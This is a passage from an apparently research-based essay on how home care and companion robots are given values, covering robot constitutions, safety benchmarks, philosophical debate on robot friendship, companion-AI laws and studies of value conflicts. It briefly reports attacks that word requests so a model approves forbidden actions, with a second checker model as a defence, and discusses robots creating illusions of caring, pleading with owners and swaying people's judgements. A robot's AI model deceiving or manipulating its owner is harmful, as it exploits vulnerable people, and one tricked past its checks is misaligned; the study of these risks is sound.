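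Generated constitutions can contain the same conflict. Under one that the researchers made from images, the robot should not hesitate to seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe, but it must also obtain consent before performing any action. The researchers list conflicts between rules as a problem for future work. A model checker can search for such conflicts in SLEEC rules and prove that none remain, but no comparable search exists for everything an English sentence might mean.

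### When the model supplies the meaning

Critics can therefore say that the text only appears to govern the robot, because the model decides what "serious danger" means. The live video trials provide some evidence for this view. The model once refused to let a person cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it counted as a living thing.

Sermanet and colleagues accept that every rule has unclear cases and that a constitution works only with a model's common sense. They count the banana as a failure but not the egg, because people disagree about using animals. In their view, people can use such cases to find where a rule needs more detail or where their own values conflict. They also argue that robots would need a common set of governing principles even if constitutions didn't improve the scores.

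That is a good reason to write the rules down, because the woman's daughter can argue with the phrase "serious danger" more easily than with a judgement that nobody recorded. Editing also removes some rules that would be bad for a home. One generated rule told the robot to avoid door handles unless an adult was supervising. That might suit some healthcare settings, but in the woman's flat it could stop the robot from opening the door to an ambulance crew. However, people can correct only the readings they know about, and the robot would appear to behave the same way under both readings of the sample constitution until the woman fell.

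### Whether good answers lead to good conduct

ASIMOV tests whether a model can judge if a ready-made instruction is acceptable. A robot in a flat has to detect that someone has fallen, identify the options and act in time, and a model that judges written instructions well may do these things badly.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested some of these abilities with a new version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images with written limits on what the robot may do. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge how serious it is, and predict what would change if the robot told the grandmother.

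On the written scenarios, the three strongest models recognized the type of risk 92.3% of the time on average. The best scores were 74% for predicting how an action would affect the risk and 66% for judging how serious the injury would be afterwards. All the model families were worse at recognizing risks in video than in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment to prevent an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second in only 56% of the videos.

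The test with written limits is the closest to a constitution. A prompt might tell the model that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms and ask it to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The limits were clear, but the models had to work out from the picture which objects the limits covered. A home robot with a rule about falls also has to work out from what it sees whether the rule applies.

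These failures may be fairly easy to reduce. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 further examples in which it listed every object and checked each against the limit before answering. It then broke the limits less often than any other model. Giving models more time to reason also helped, but a robot may not have that time in an emergency, such as when someone is falling.

The models in that study date from 2025. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model for robots built on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). According to IT Brief UK, the company claims that this is its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced another model and said that it improves safety. Both safety claims are the developer's own assessments. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini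 Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google has no plans to sell robots to consumers soon.

With the July release, Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests how a model handles safety and uncertainty while directing a robot. According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, it tests whether the model refuses risky actions and asks a person for help when it should. This is closer to what the woman needs, because a robot unsure how to interpret "serious danger" could ask her another question. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model under set conditions and doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

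Researchers have also begun to independently test how models behave when they control a robot. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models four unsafe instructions each and recorded how often they refused. Four of the six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. A robot in a home should refuse more reliably than that, and this instruction is much easier to judge than a request to keep quiet about a fall.

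Another way to test conduct is to record the robot's movements and compare them with its rules. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark called SAFE-SMART that turns safety requirements in ordinary language into formulas about what must happen and when, and checks a vehicle's path against them. A team could check a rule like "call within four minutes" the same way, but it would have to decide what to measure before it could check "be a good friend".

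Google DeepMind uses other safeguards alongside a constitution. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about safety before acting and separate systems handle physical dangers such as collisions. A collision system can stop the robot from knocking the woman over even if the model misapplies its rules, but it can't help the robot decide whom to call.

### A second model as a check

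People can also word a request so that a model classifies a forbidden action as acceptable. Sermanet and colleagues propose giving the constitution to a separate, protected model that checks every command before it reaches the robot's body. They tested this check on seven driving situations in which an attack had already produced a dangerous command. The second model caught all seven with some generated constitutions and five with Anthropic's nine principles. But it also caught all seven without a constitution when its prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real.

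In this small trial, the separate check may have mattered more than the rules. The researchers haven't built the full protected system, and they say their constitutions are for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees. In the case of the woman on the floor, a second model could block a stranger's command to unlock her door. But it would still have to interpret "serious danger", and if its interpretation differed from the first model's, the robot would need some way to choose between the two.

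## The case against giving robots these roles

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to sell a robot as a "friend and protector", because a machine shouldn't have that role. In their view, no method of specifying the robot's values can fix this, even if the maker interviews everyone in the building, proves the rules, learns the owner's preferences and writes a careful constitution.

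### Whether a robot friend depends on deception

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines*, examine proposals to give lonely older people robot companions. Their main argument has four premises:

1. Robots can't care about anyone. At most they can imitate caring.
2. If a woman feels loved by her robot and is happier for it, she is almost always mistaken about what it is.
3. People want to have friends, not merely to believe that they have them, so her mistake doesn't give her what she wants.
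4. Intending to deceive people is wrong, even if it makes them happier.

They conclude that it is unethical to put robots in roles that depend on people feeling cared for.

To support the first premise, they point out that caring includes responses that make sense only between beings with similar frailties, such as crying with a friend who is suffering. They think robots are unlikely ever to respond in this way, but accept that the case would be different for a robot capable of real affection. To support the third, they use Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people convincing experiences of a better life. They argue that most of us would refuse to move into it because we want our lives to be a certain way, not just to seem so.

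Sparrow and Sparrow worry that a woman will think her robot is pleased to see her, perhaps without ever putting the thought into words. She could think this even if she knows that the robot isn't a person. Their worry therefore applies even to a companion robot like ElliQ, which The Ethics Centre, an Australian ethics organisation, says doesn't pretend to be anything but technology. *Friends are not “electric” (characters)* (Coggins, 2025) cites research that gives the worry some support, finding that even people who know that robots can't understand them regularly behave as though robots can. But behaviour is weak evidence of belief, since people also shout at referees on television without thinking the referees can hear them.

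Some owners may enjoy a robot's greeting without being deceived. Sparrow and Sparrow allow for this in a footnote, but they compare the pleasure to having an interesting view from the window and doubt that it would do much lasting good. When they wrote this, they judged that no robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. The later finding that conversations with AI companions can relieve loneliness makes the footnote less convincing, although it doesn't show what the people in those conversations believed about the AI.

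The reply is weakest for people with dementia, who may not be able to keep in mind that the robot is a machine. The Ethics Centre reports that some people think this shouldn't matter if a cuddly robot brings comfort. Sparrow and Sparrow would have to say that the comfort is worth little because it rests on a mistake. That is harder to accept in the case of a woman who is frightened every evening and calms down when she holds the robot.

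A robot can also mislead people without anybody intending it to. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create an illusion that it feels or understands, which can lead people to trust it with the care of vulnerable people. They call for legislation and a framework for assessing sensitive uses. A team could start checking for this illusion by asking owners, after six months, whether the robot worries about them when they are out. If a third say yes, the robot has misled them, regardless of how it was marketed.

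Apart from deception, Sparrow and Sparrow object that robots would leave residents with less human contact. They expect managers to replace staff with robots, because staff accounted for 75–80% of the running costs of high-level care in the Australian care homes they describe. A cleaner may be the only person a resident talks to that day. When he asks where she wants her chair, he treats her wishes as important, and Sparrow and Sparrow doubt a robot can do that. They accept robots that lift residents or carry trays, as long as staff hours don't fall.

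Their own test is to have older people hear from both roboticists and critics, then ask them whether they want the robots. The choice must include realistic alternatives, such as a human carer for fewer hours. Interviews in value sensitive design usually start after somebody has proposed a robot, so this test would add a question to them.

### Whether a robot could be a friend anyway

*The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (Danaher, 2019) rejects the first step of the deception argument. Danaher argues that we can reasonably regard robots as friends even in the most demanding sense, Aristotle's ideal of virtue friendship. Even if we reject that claim, he argues, robots can still fill lesser friendship roles and complement friendships between people.

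Coggins (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, reconstructs an argument from Danaher and others and calls it the performance account. On this account, nobody can see into a friend's mind. Friends tell white lies and feign interest in dull stories, but we still count them as friends because they consistently behave like friends. A robot that consistently behaves like a friend should therefore count as one too.

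Coggins replies that friendships begin when someone stops performing. He gives the example of a gay man who lets his colleagues think he is straight because he was treated badly at an earlier workplace. Over several lunches he comes to trust one colleague and tells her the truth. Telling her means dropping the act, which invites her to become his friend. Coggins argues that becoming someone's friend requires telling them something true about one's own experience. On this view, robots have no experiences, so a robot that says it was lonely in its last home is making that up, and robots can't become friends.

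The premise about people is probably the weaker one. Two men who have played chess every Thursday for twenty years without discussing anything personal may well call each other friends. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* offers a compromise, arguing that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with social robots, without deception. A maker who took this view would still have to specify which parts of friendship the robot supplies, just as a maker offering as-if friendship would.

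Coggins also raises two privacy objections, which hold whether or not "friend" is the right word for a robot. Most robots send what they hear to their manufacturer, so when an owner confides in one, the company may hear it too. Even if the recordings never leave her home, a robot that acts like a friend can draw out secrets she would want to tell only someone who cares about her. An engineer can check for the first problem by monitoring the robot's network traffic. To address the second, the team could forbid the robot from making up personal disclosures, such as "I've felt like that too", and search its conversations for them.

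### A tool that somebody answers for

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that people are responsible for what robots do because they design them, own them and determine their goals, if only indirectly by choosing how they learn. She says that presenting a robot as a peer obscures this responsibility and encourages owners to spend time and money on it that would do more good if spent on people. She concludes that robots should be "built, marketed and considered legally as slaves, not companion peers". By "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own, and she thinks such servants are useful because nobody is dehumanised.

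On this view, if a robot fails to call for help after a fall, its operator or the company that built it badly is at fault, as with a dishwasher. The maker can't excuse the failure by saying that the robot made an ethical decision. Bryson compares the alternative to an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi.

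She also says builders should avoid human shapes where they can, let owners see the program as well as the friendly face, and continuously back up the robot's memory off-site, so that nobody in a fire hesitates over whether to save the robot or a person. The backup would raise Coggins's worry about confidences leaving the home, unless the maker encrypted it so that only the owner could read it.

Ordinary people may find her proposal quite natural, since far more of those in the 2005 Hertfordshire survey wanted a servant than a friend.

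Critics of the tool view say that it leaves out how people respond to machines. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) points to elderly patients who become attached to care robots and children who treat AI tutors as trusted mentors, and argues that product liability alone can't deal with such relationships. Bryson accepts that people will name and pet their robots, and concedes that becoming attached to one may sometimes benefit an isolated person. She thinks relatives and neighbours will help owners remember what a robot is, as they do for people who talk to their plants. But robots, unlike plants, answer, and the people most likely to buy a companion are often those with few relatives or neighbours to remind them.

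Calling the robot a tool is therefore more useful for deciding who is responsible for it than for predicting how its owner will feel about it. But if a maker is responsible for everything its tool does, it is also responsible for owners' foreseeable attachment to the robot, and should include that attachment among the hazards it tests for.

### Whether robots need moral reasoning

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) addresses the protector role. It reviews the reasons researchers have given for building *artificial moral agents*, which it defines as machines that reason about right and wrong without a person's input at the time.

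| Reason for building moral machines | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's answer |
|---|---|
| Robots will inevitably work where lives are at stake | So do therapy dogs, and nobody expects them to reason about ethics |
| Moral reasoning will stop robots hurting people | Lawnmowers have guards, and nobody runs a chainsaw in a nursery |
| Complex robots will meet situations that nobody predicted | Limit where they work |
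| The public will trust moral robots | It is inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and ask people to trust it |
| A moral robot can refuse immoral requests | It is often unclear what counts as misuse, as when an elderly man asks for a fourth glass of wine |
| Robots could reason better than people | There is no agreed standard to judge them by, and people may lose moral skill if they stop practising |
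| Building them will teach us about human morality | People's moral judgement also depends on emotion and circumstances, which ethical theories leave out |

They argue that such machines would place new demands on society, so sellers need a good reason to offer them, and that none of the reasons given is good enough. They conclude that governments should put a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. In their view, makers really want safe robots and should call them that.

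Their argument depends heavily on the distinction between working in a morally serious setting and having a moral role there. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and reports them to the operator. Lives depend on the call, but the operator still decides what to do.

In a reply, Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), including Alan Winfield, distinguish implicitly ethical machines, which their designers build to avoid unethical consequences, from explicitly ethical ones, which are designed to behave ethically. A lawnmower guard seems implicitly ethical. So does a care robot that follows SLEEC rules, because people made the moral choices when they wrote the rules. The Andersons' robot looks explicitly ethical because it works out for itself which duty prevails, and the moratorium would presumably keep it off the market. A robot with a constitution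 is harder to classify, since people wrote the text but the model interprets "serious danger".

The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. A robot strong enough to hurt somebody needs constraints, whether its maker calls them ethics or safety. But "safe" is less helpful when every option could do harm. A guard keeps fingers away from a blade, and there is no reason to want them near it. After a fall, calling for help against the woman's wishes and leaving her on the floor can both harm her, and no guard prevents both harms. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the robot should work like Corti, passing on what it detects so that a person can decide. This would work as long as the woman allows the robot to pass on the information and someone answers the call.

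### Replacing "protector" with a job

If the sceptics are right, the maker should stop asking what a good protector would do and describe a job. Suppose it sells a robot that "detects falls and calls a named contact". The team might write these requirements:

| Part of the job | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Detects 95 of 100 falls in the kitchen, hall and living room within 30 seconds | Actors fall in a furnished test flat |
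| Asking | Asks whether to call, and treats a minute's silence as a yes | Actors agree, refuse or say nothing |
| Calling | Rings her sister, then a neighbour if her sister doesn't answer | Test calls with the sister's phone switched off |
| Accepting a refusal | Doesn't call, but asks again every ten minutes and calls if she stops answering | An actor refuses, then goes quiet |

A buyer can read this in a minute and disagree with it. She can also compare the robot with the alternatives. Sparrow and Sparrow note that many frail people already benefit from alarm pendants, and that a robot has to improve on them. This robot would help an unconscious person who can't press a button, but a pendant also works in the bathroom and the garden.

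The job also doesn't reward the robot for some of a protector's worst habits, such as keeping her away from the stairs or the park. She is less likely to rely on the robot for things it can't do, and her sister knows what she has agreed to do.

Writing the job down also exposes practical problems. Suppose the woman falls twice a year, but once a month the robot mistakes something else for a fall, such as her kneeling to look under the sofa. About 12 of the 14 alerts each year would then be false. If the robot called her sister every time, her sister might soon stop answering. Asking the woman first whether she is all right would prevent most of these calls, but not when she has taken out her hearing aid and can't hear the question.

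She loses help with everything that nobody listed. If a pan catches fire or she has chest pains in her armchair, the robot can do nothing and still meet every requirement. From the name "protector", the designers at least knew that these cases mattered. The maker can add smoke and chest pains to the job, but each addition needs its own tests and may conflict with the others, as the care robot's smoke rule conflicted with its rule about refusals. Even if a vague role shouldn't appear on the box, it may still help people think of cases in the design meeting.

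Whoever writes a robot's job description still has to make moral choices, such as whether to treat silence as consent and whether to accept a refusal. These choices are easier to find in a four-line description than in the word "protector".

"Friend" is harder to replace with a list of tasks. A team can check whether a robot plays cribbage on request, reminds its owner about choir practice and ends the conversation when she says goodbye. But if she bought it for company in the evenings, she may not care much about those tasks. And if the same robot can chat about anything, its job description has to include limits on the chat, because no longer calling it a friend doesn't change what it says.

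### What the law already requires

Lawmakers have started to limit what companion products may do, mostly with chatbots in mind. Some of their rules also apply to robots.

| Law | Does it reach a talking home robot? | Main requirements | How authorities or users enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026 | Probably, if the robot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Simple voice assistants are exempt | A notice that it is AI if a reasonable person might think it human, a published protocol on suicide and self-harm, and reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors | Injured users can sue, and operators must report to the state each year from July 2027 |
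| EU AI Act | Yes, through the AI inside it | No manipulation, or exploitation of age or disability, that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A notice that it is AI unless this is obvious | National authorities investigate and can impose fines |
| EU Machinery Regulation, applying from January 2027 | Only if the robot counts as machinery, and many household appliances don't | Safe contact with people, attention to psychological stress and, where relevant, communication of what the machine is about to do | The maker assesses the machine, and an outside body must be involved if self-learning software performs a safety function |
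| EU Toy Safety Regulation, applying from August 2030 | Only if the robot is a toy | A safety assessment that takes children's mental health into account | The maker assesses the toy, and national authorities check products on sale |

The Californian and European notices correct the belief that one is talking to a human, which hardly anybody holds about a robot shaped like a desk lamp. Neither notice corrects the belief that troubles Sparrow and Sparrow, which is that the robot misses its owner.

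The AI Act's ban on manipulation comes closer, since it could in principle cover a robot that pleads with its owner not to go out. But an authority would have to show that significant harm was likely. The pleading may delay the owner by only a minute or two, which would be hard to call significant harm on one evening, even if repeated pleading mattered over a year.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so giving a robot a narrow job wouldn't excuse the maker from dealing with all other risks. If frail owners are likely to lean on a fall-detecting robot when they get up, the maker has to plan for that, even though supporting them isn't the robot's job.

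None of the four laws bans the words "friend" or "protector" as such, and none settles whether a robot should call for help when its owner doesn't want it to.

China has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for emotional interaction. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. A tester could check part of this with the kind of farewell audit already used on companion apps. Digital Policy Alert also places the national internet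 office at the centre of a multi-layered system of supervision, and Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that providers are liable if they don't comply.

Separate Chinese rules from March 2026 may affect a robot before it reaches anyone's home. According to Latham & Watkins, the rules require organisations whose AI work could pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs expert review.

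Chinese makers already sell bodies for this kind of AI. UBTech had taken more than 13,000 pre-orders for its life-size humanoids by early July, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). The company markets them for "emotional companionship" but says they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". That disclaimer rules out three roles without specifying what emotional companionship includes. Two industry bodies have also issued a voluntary initiative on such robots.

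The draft of the Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration published for comment in December 2025 covered products and services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally, whether or not they have a body. It would have barred providers from making the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These were proposals, and a maker has to follow the Measures as finally issued. One clause described a job very close to the fall detector's. Providers would have had to help older users name an emergency contact, and to notify that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger, but the clause didn't cover what to do if the user asked them not to.

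## What people and models choose when values conflict

People need a standard of right conduct to decide when a robot may ignore its owner's request not to call for help, and to score a robot's decision as correct or mistaken. They disagree about where the standard should come from, and there are four main candidates.

| Standard | Who relies on it | How it would settle a refusal of help after a fall |
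|---|---|---|
| The majority | Researchers who score a model against people's labels, as in the ASIMOV benchmark | Ask several hundred people and take the most common answer |
| The individual user | Researchers who infer a reward function from one person's choices | Find out what this woman wants |
| Experts | The Andersons, who had ethicists judge cases | Ask ethicists, and perhaps doctors |
| The law | Writers of SLEEC rules, in part, and critics who want makers to answer for their products | Apply the rules on competence and consent |

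Each of these has a weakness. A majority vote can override a woman's decisions about her own body, and her wishes alone aren't enough to decide matters that affect other people in the home. The Andersons' ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, and the law doesn't regulate most household conduct. Teams that use value sensitive design start by considering everyone the robot affects, but still have to decide how much more the owner's view should count than her daughter's.

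A maker could pick any of the four standards if they nearly always gave the same answer. Researchers have begun to measure how much people agree with one another and how much AI models agree with people.

### How often people agree about a companion robot

*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in everyday situations at home. The researchers all work for a robot company, Xdream Robotics. They prepared 210 written scenarios and a list of 18 behaviours, such as comforting someone, keeping quiet company, exploring the room and docking to recharge. About ten of the behaviours were possible in a typical scenario. Participants answered in Chinese and usually judged 40 scenarios each. They marked behaviours as appropriate or inappropriate and chose the one the robot should put first.

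On average, the most common first choice in a scenario received 51.5% of the votes. A robot that always followed the most popular choice would therefore depart from the person's first choice about half the time.

People often accept a behaviour that they wouldn't choose, though. In one scenario, the robot's battery is low and in about 25 minutes it has a task that involves moving around. Of 17 people, 14 thought it appropriate for the robot to dock, and 11 of the 16 with a valid first choice put docking first. Twelve thought it appropriate for the robot to keep the user quiet company, but only one put that first.

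The questionnaire also repeated one scenario for each participant. Of the 99 people with usable records, 43 made the same first choice both times and 56 changed it. Random choice among the ten behaviours would have produced only about 10 repeats, so the answers weren't arbitrary. But the changes make it hard to use an individual's preference as the standard, because a test that treated participants' initial answers as correct would have marked most of their later answers wrong.

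Xu and colleagues warn that a single repeated question can't distinguish inattention from a real change of mind. Some people may also have found two behaviours almost equally good. If Edith comes home upset, she might choose comfort one time and quiet company another without having changed her values. The result doesn't show that people would change their minds as easily about whether to call an ambulance.

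### What differs between countries

A company that sells robots abroad might want to set different values for each country. For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), Li, Milani and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China to rate a home robot's options in 15 situations. Each option stood for a norm, such as protecting people from danger or considering their feelings. Ratings ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

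| Situation | What the robot does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Enters at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupts to tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Somebody asks its opinion of an outfit | Answers honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
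| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |

The two groups agreed on some points. Both chose telling only the owner as the best response to the allergy. Both also chose to have the robot move aside for a person walking on the wrong side of a hallway, and to have it ask for missing payment details instead of looking them up in past purchases.

Even where national averages differ, they can be a poor guide to what an individual wants. Nationality explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings for entering the bathroom at once, because people within each country disagreed widely. An owner's country would therefore be little help in predicting whether she wanted the robot to knock. People were also more willing to have the robot enter at once for a fire than for a burst pipe.

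Nationality explained far more of the variation (39%) in ratings for doing nothing about the allergy. Li and colleagues suggest this is because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups may care equally about the guest but disagree about how dangerous food allergies are, a medical question that a doctor could help to settle.

The Chinese respondents were also about ten years younger on average and more of them were women, so culture may not account for all of the differences.

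In one situation, loyalty, which many people expect of a friend, conflicts with honesty. The robot has seen an accident that its owner may be responsible for, and someone is investigating. Across both countries, people gave the highest average rating, 5.40, to a robot that provides evidence only if its owner tells it to. Always telling the truth averaged 4.71, and giving only evidence that favours the owner averaged 3.95. A court might demand the robot's recording whatever the owner wanted, so a robot that followed the highest-rated option could break the law.

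People's judgements can also depend on whether researchers ask before or after the robot acts. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) told participants about a runaway train that will kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants judged whether diverting the train was permissible before they learned the decision, then rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved. Japanese and American participants differed somewhat in the norms they applied to the robot, but both groups blamed a robot more than a human for failing to divert the train.

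The study didn't test a fall at home, which is very different from a train crash. If the pattern also holds there, a robot that respected a woman's refusal of help would attract more blame after her death than a neighbour who did the same. A maker worried about blame would then have a reason to build a robot that always calls for help, even if most owners had asked for one that follows their wishes.

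### How well models predict what people want

Xu and colleagues also gave their scenarios to seven language models. Each model answered under 16 personality descriptions, and its most common answer counted as its vote. The table compares the votes of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with the results of two simple methods.

| Method | Matches the person's first choice | Person had marked it appropriate | Person had marked it inappropriate |
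|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Choose what people preferred most often in other scenarios | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| Follow GPT-5.6 Sol's votes | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |

In the middle row, behaviours that people like in general were unwelcome more often than behaviours picked at random, so a robot that follows the majority's preferences and ignores the situation can choose very badly.

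GPT-5.6 Sol matched 41.0% of these first choices. Because participants disagreed, any method that gives everybody the same answer in a scenario could have matched at most 49.1%, so the model did better than its score suggests. To exceed that limit, a robot would have to learn each person's preferences, and answers to the repeated question suggest that many choices would still be unpredictable.

The models' choices varied much less than the people's. With equal numbers of answers, people made 4.68 different first choices per scenario on average, while the models made between 2.06 and 3.46, despite their 16 personalities. The models also chose quiet behaviours more often, in 17.9% to 32.6% of answers compared with 15.4% for people. A team that asked a model to play care home residents instead of interviewing them would probably miss some of what the residents want, and might conclude that they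 want a quieter robot than they do.

These figures are limited evidence of what people and models would choose in a real home. The researchers deliberately wrote situations in which several behaviours were plausible, and both people and models read descriptions instead of dealing with a robot in the room.

### Telling a model which value comes first

If models have their own tendencies, an owner might try to correct them with an instruction such as "put my privacy first". Han and colleagues tested this with RobotValues, a set of 8,707 pictures of household scenes in which a robot must choose between actions that serve different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman crouches against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her.

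AI models produced nearly all of this material. A language model invented each situation to fit a room, a time of day and the circumstances of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. Models then proposed 17 possible actions, each meant to serve a different value listed in the HRI Value Compass or in Li and colleagues' list of norms. They wrote what the people in the scene might think of each action and used those reactions to label the value the action served. An image generator drew the scene as the robot's camera would see it. Automatic checks and then one researcher's review of the pictures reduced 16,000 situations to 8,707.

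The researchers first let ten vision-language models choose freely. They estimated a weight for each value from these choices, so that

P(the model prefers an action serving value A to one serving value B) = weight of A ÷ (weight of A + weight of B)

For example, if safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1, the model would prefer the safe action three times out of four. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) had high weights across the models, while privacy had a low weight in many of them. This tendency is not necessarily an error, because no household had said which action it wanted.

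Telling a model which value to serve provides a clearer test. Models chose a suitable action 65.3% to 79.7% of the time when the requested value was the one they already favoured in that scene, but 13.4% to 24.6% of the time when the request went against their own choice. On these conflicting requests, six of the ten models scored below the roughly 20% expected from picking actions at random.

The models failed partly because they didn't always recognize which value an action served. But even when they did, they followed a conflicting instruction only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time. Every model did slightly better when the instruction named the particular concern in the scene instead of a general norm, with scores from 15.9% to 31.2%. An owner may therefore have slightly more success with "don't read my letters" than with "respect my privacy", but she still couldn't rely on any of these models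 to obey.

Training made a much larger difference. When Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on part of the collection, its accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 17.96% to 77.80%. The test scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, so part of the gain may come from learning how that process labels actions. On a separate set of questions about values, unrelated to robots, the model's accuracy rose only from 47.98% to 53.50%.

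Most of the ten models are small, with two to eight billion parameters, and the researchers left out Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because testing it would have cost too much. Larger models may follow such instructions far better. The value labels also came from a model, and people checked only about a hundred examples at each main stage. A low score means that a tested model's answers differed from those labels, which is weaker evidence than a complaint from someone who lives with the robot.

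### Whether models adjust to the country

A maker could also tell the model where the robot works and let it adapt. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examined whether models do this when two people need help at once. In one of its nine scenarios, a companion robot can comfort either a child or a grandparent, and the other will be distressed for the night. In total, four language models made 57,600 choices in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for robots serving the United States, China, Japan and Mexico.

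The comparison came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. People in all four countries tended to favour younger people, people of higher status and larger groups, but to different degrees. For each pair of countries, Ng and Kasneci checked whether the model showed the stronger tendency in the same country as people did. Their score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. Perfect agreement would score 1, and the models scored 0.086 overall.

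Some models gave the same answer everywhere, and others varied in the wrong direction. The models matched the human pattern less closely in Chinese and Japanese than in English and Spanish. The only prompts that helped consistently were those that described local tendencies and gave examples on both sides. Asking the model to reason step by step sometimes made the results worse.

These results don't show that the models chose wrongly. Preferences about fatal car crashes may not carry over to comforting a grandfather, and the models tested, including GPT-4o, are no longer current. Ng and Kasneci also stress that the survey measures what people tend to prefer, not what a robot should do. Many people would object to a robot that helped a chief executive before a homeless patient, even in a country whose citizens favour people of higher status.

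### When the robot influences the person judging it

All of these tests assume the robot doesn't influence people's answers, but an owner who has just heard her robot's opinion may no longer judge it neutrally.

In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots, which are heads with projected faces. Each participant looked at a set of pictures that represented a human value and chose which of two words described it better. Both robots then gave their answers, and the participant could keep or change the original choice.

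Between rounds, the robots also described pictures. The "value-aware" robot connected what it saw with human life, for example by remarking how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other described only visible details such as the colours. Most participants could tell which was which, and they rated the value-aware robot as more loyal.

| Who disagreed with the participant | Share of answers that changed |
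|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0% |
| Only the value-aware robot | 2.83% |
| Only the other robot | 1.02% |
| Both robots | 22.73% |

The researchers had expected people to rely more on the value-aware robot, but the small difference between the two robots could easily be due to chance. Two robots together had a much stronger effect, and people also took longer to answer when both disagreed with them. The percentages are based on few answers, since 22.73% is about 15 changes in 66 trials. Earlier studies have conflicting results on whether people conform to groups of robots.

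The researchers had also deliberately chosen pictures that either word could describe, so participants who changed an answer may have noticed something new without giving up anything important. But disagreements about a robot's values are often ambiguous in the same way. In the evacuation experiment, people followed even a single robot in what seemed to be an emergency.

When a team tests a robot by asking people whether they approve of its choices, the robot's arguments can influence their answers. Suppose a robot tells Edith that it rang her sister because a good friend would have, and then asks whether that was right. If she says yes, the team can't tell whether the robot found out what she valued or persuaded her. The team should ask her what she would want before the robot gives its opinion. It could also run trials in which the robot argues for calling the sister half the time and against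 it the other half. If people approve of whichever action the robot recommends, their approval is weak evidence that the action was right.

### Testing for unwanted acts and for preferred ones

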